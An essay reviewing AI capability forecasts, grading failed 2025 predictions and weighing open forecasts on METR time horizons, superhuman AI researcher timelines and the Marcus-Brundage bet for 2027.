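*2025 in AI predictions*, a graded list, contains several bold claims that failed. Victor Taelin, a programmer, said he was willing to bet up to $100,000 that AGI would exist by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could, which was specific enough for the list to mark the prediction false. The list rates Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as only "mostly false", because AI was already better than people at some things and much worse at others.

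Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that in 2025 a particular series of OpenAI models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. None did, but 60% forecasts should fail four times in ten, so judging his accuracy would take many such forecasts.

People also remember the forecasts that were strikingly right or wrong. If a hundred commentators each make a different prediction with a 5% chance of coming true, about five will look prophetic. One famous failure can also make a whole group look foolish. Collecting every forecast before its result is known, as the AI Digest survey did, avoids both problems.

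### Forecasts still open

Several forecasts come due at the end of December 2026. One central trajectory from the AI 2027 model puts the 80% horizon then at about three working weeks, or 120 hours. In the METR data that Malo and colleagues used, the latest model was released in April 2026 and had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. Reaching 120 hours would take more than five doublings in about eight months, so this prediction will almost certainly fail, even though AI's effect on research may be ahead of the scenario.

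Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts much longer horizons for fairly difficult software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It forecasts that by the end of 2026, agents will have a horizon on these tasks of years to decades at 50% reliability, and of hours or days at 90%. Testing this would require an agreed set of such tasks, and the choice of tasks could change the result greatly.

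Malo and colleagues' faster trend reaches a 50% horizon of one working week around December 2026 and one working month around September 2027. Their slower trend reaches the same points in November 2027 and November 2028. They present these dates as extrapolations of a benchmark. METR has stopped updating the series they used, so checking the dates would require a way to compare old and new measurements.

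In the AI Futures Project's newest forecast, Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

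Their method has also changed. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called time horizons a weak basis for predicting an automated coder, because nobody knows what horizon it would need or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Only the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles, so a speed-up of 1.5 times becomes 2 times after one doubling and 3 times after two.

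The November update used several such methods, with results ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the methods rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's figures about itself. The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if companies or governments do slow development, nobody will be able to tell whether it would otherwise have come true.

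Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction but considers it unlikely to come true, and would have preferred a more precise prediction with intermediate milestones. Sceptics have made vague predictions too. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. Depending on what "meaningfully" means, METR's November estimate could already be evidence against that prediction.

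A bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, has clearer terms. They listed ten tasks, and Brundage wins if a panel of judges decides that AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. One task is to reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert, without just joining existing libraries together. Marcus also predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

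Agents already write programs of 10,000 lines, so the dispute will be about "reliably" and "bug-free". Tests can't prove that a program has no bugs, and few human programmers could promise that many lines without one. If the judges read the condition literally, AI could fail it while writing better code than most professionals. If they accept any program that passes a thorough set of tests, the task becomes much easier and much closer to what developers already train models to do.
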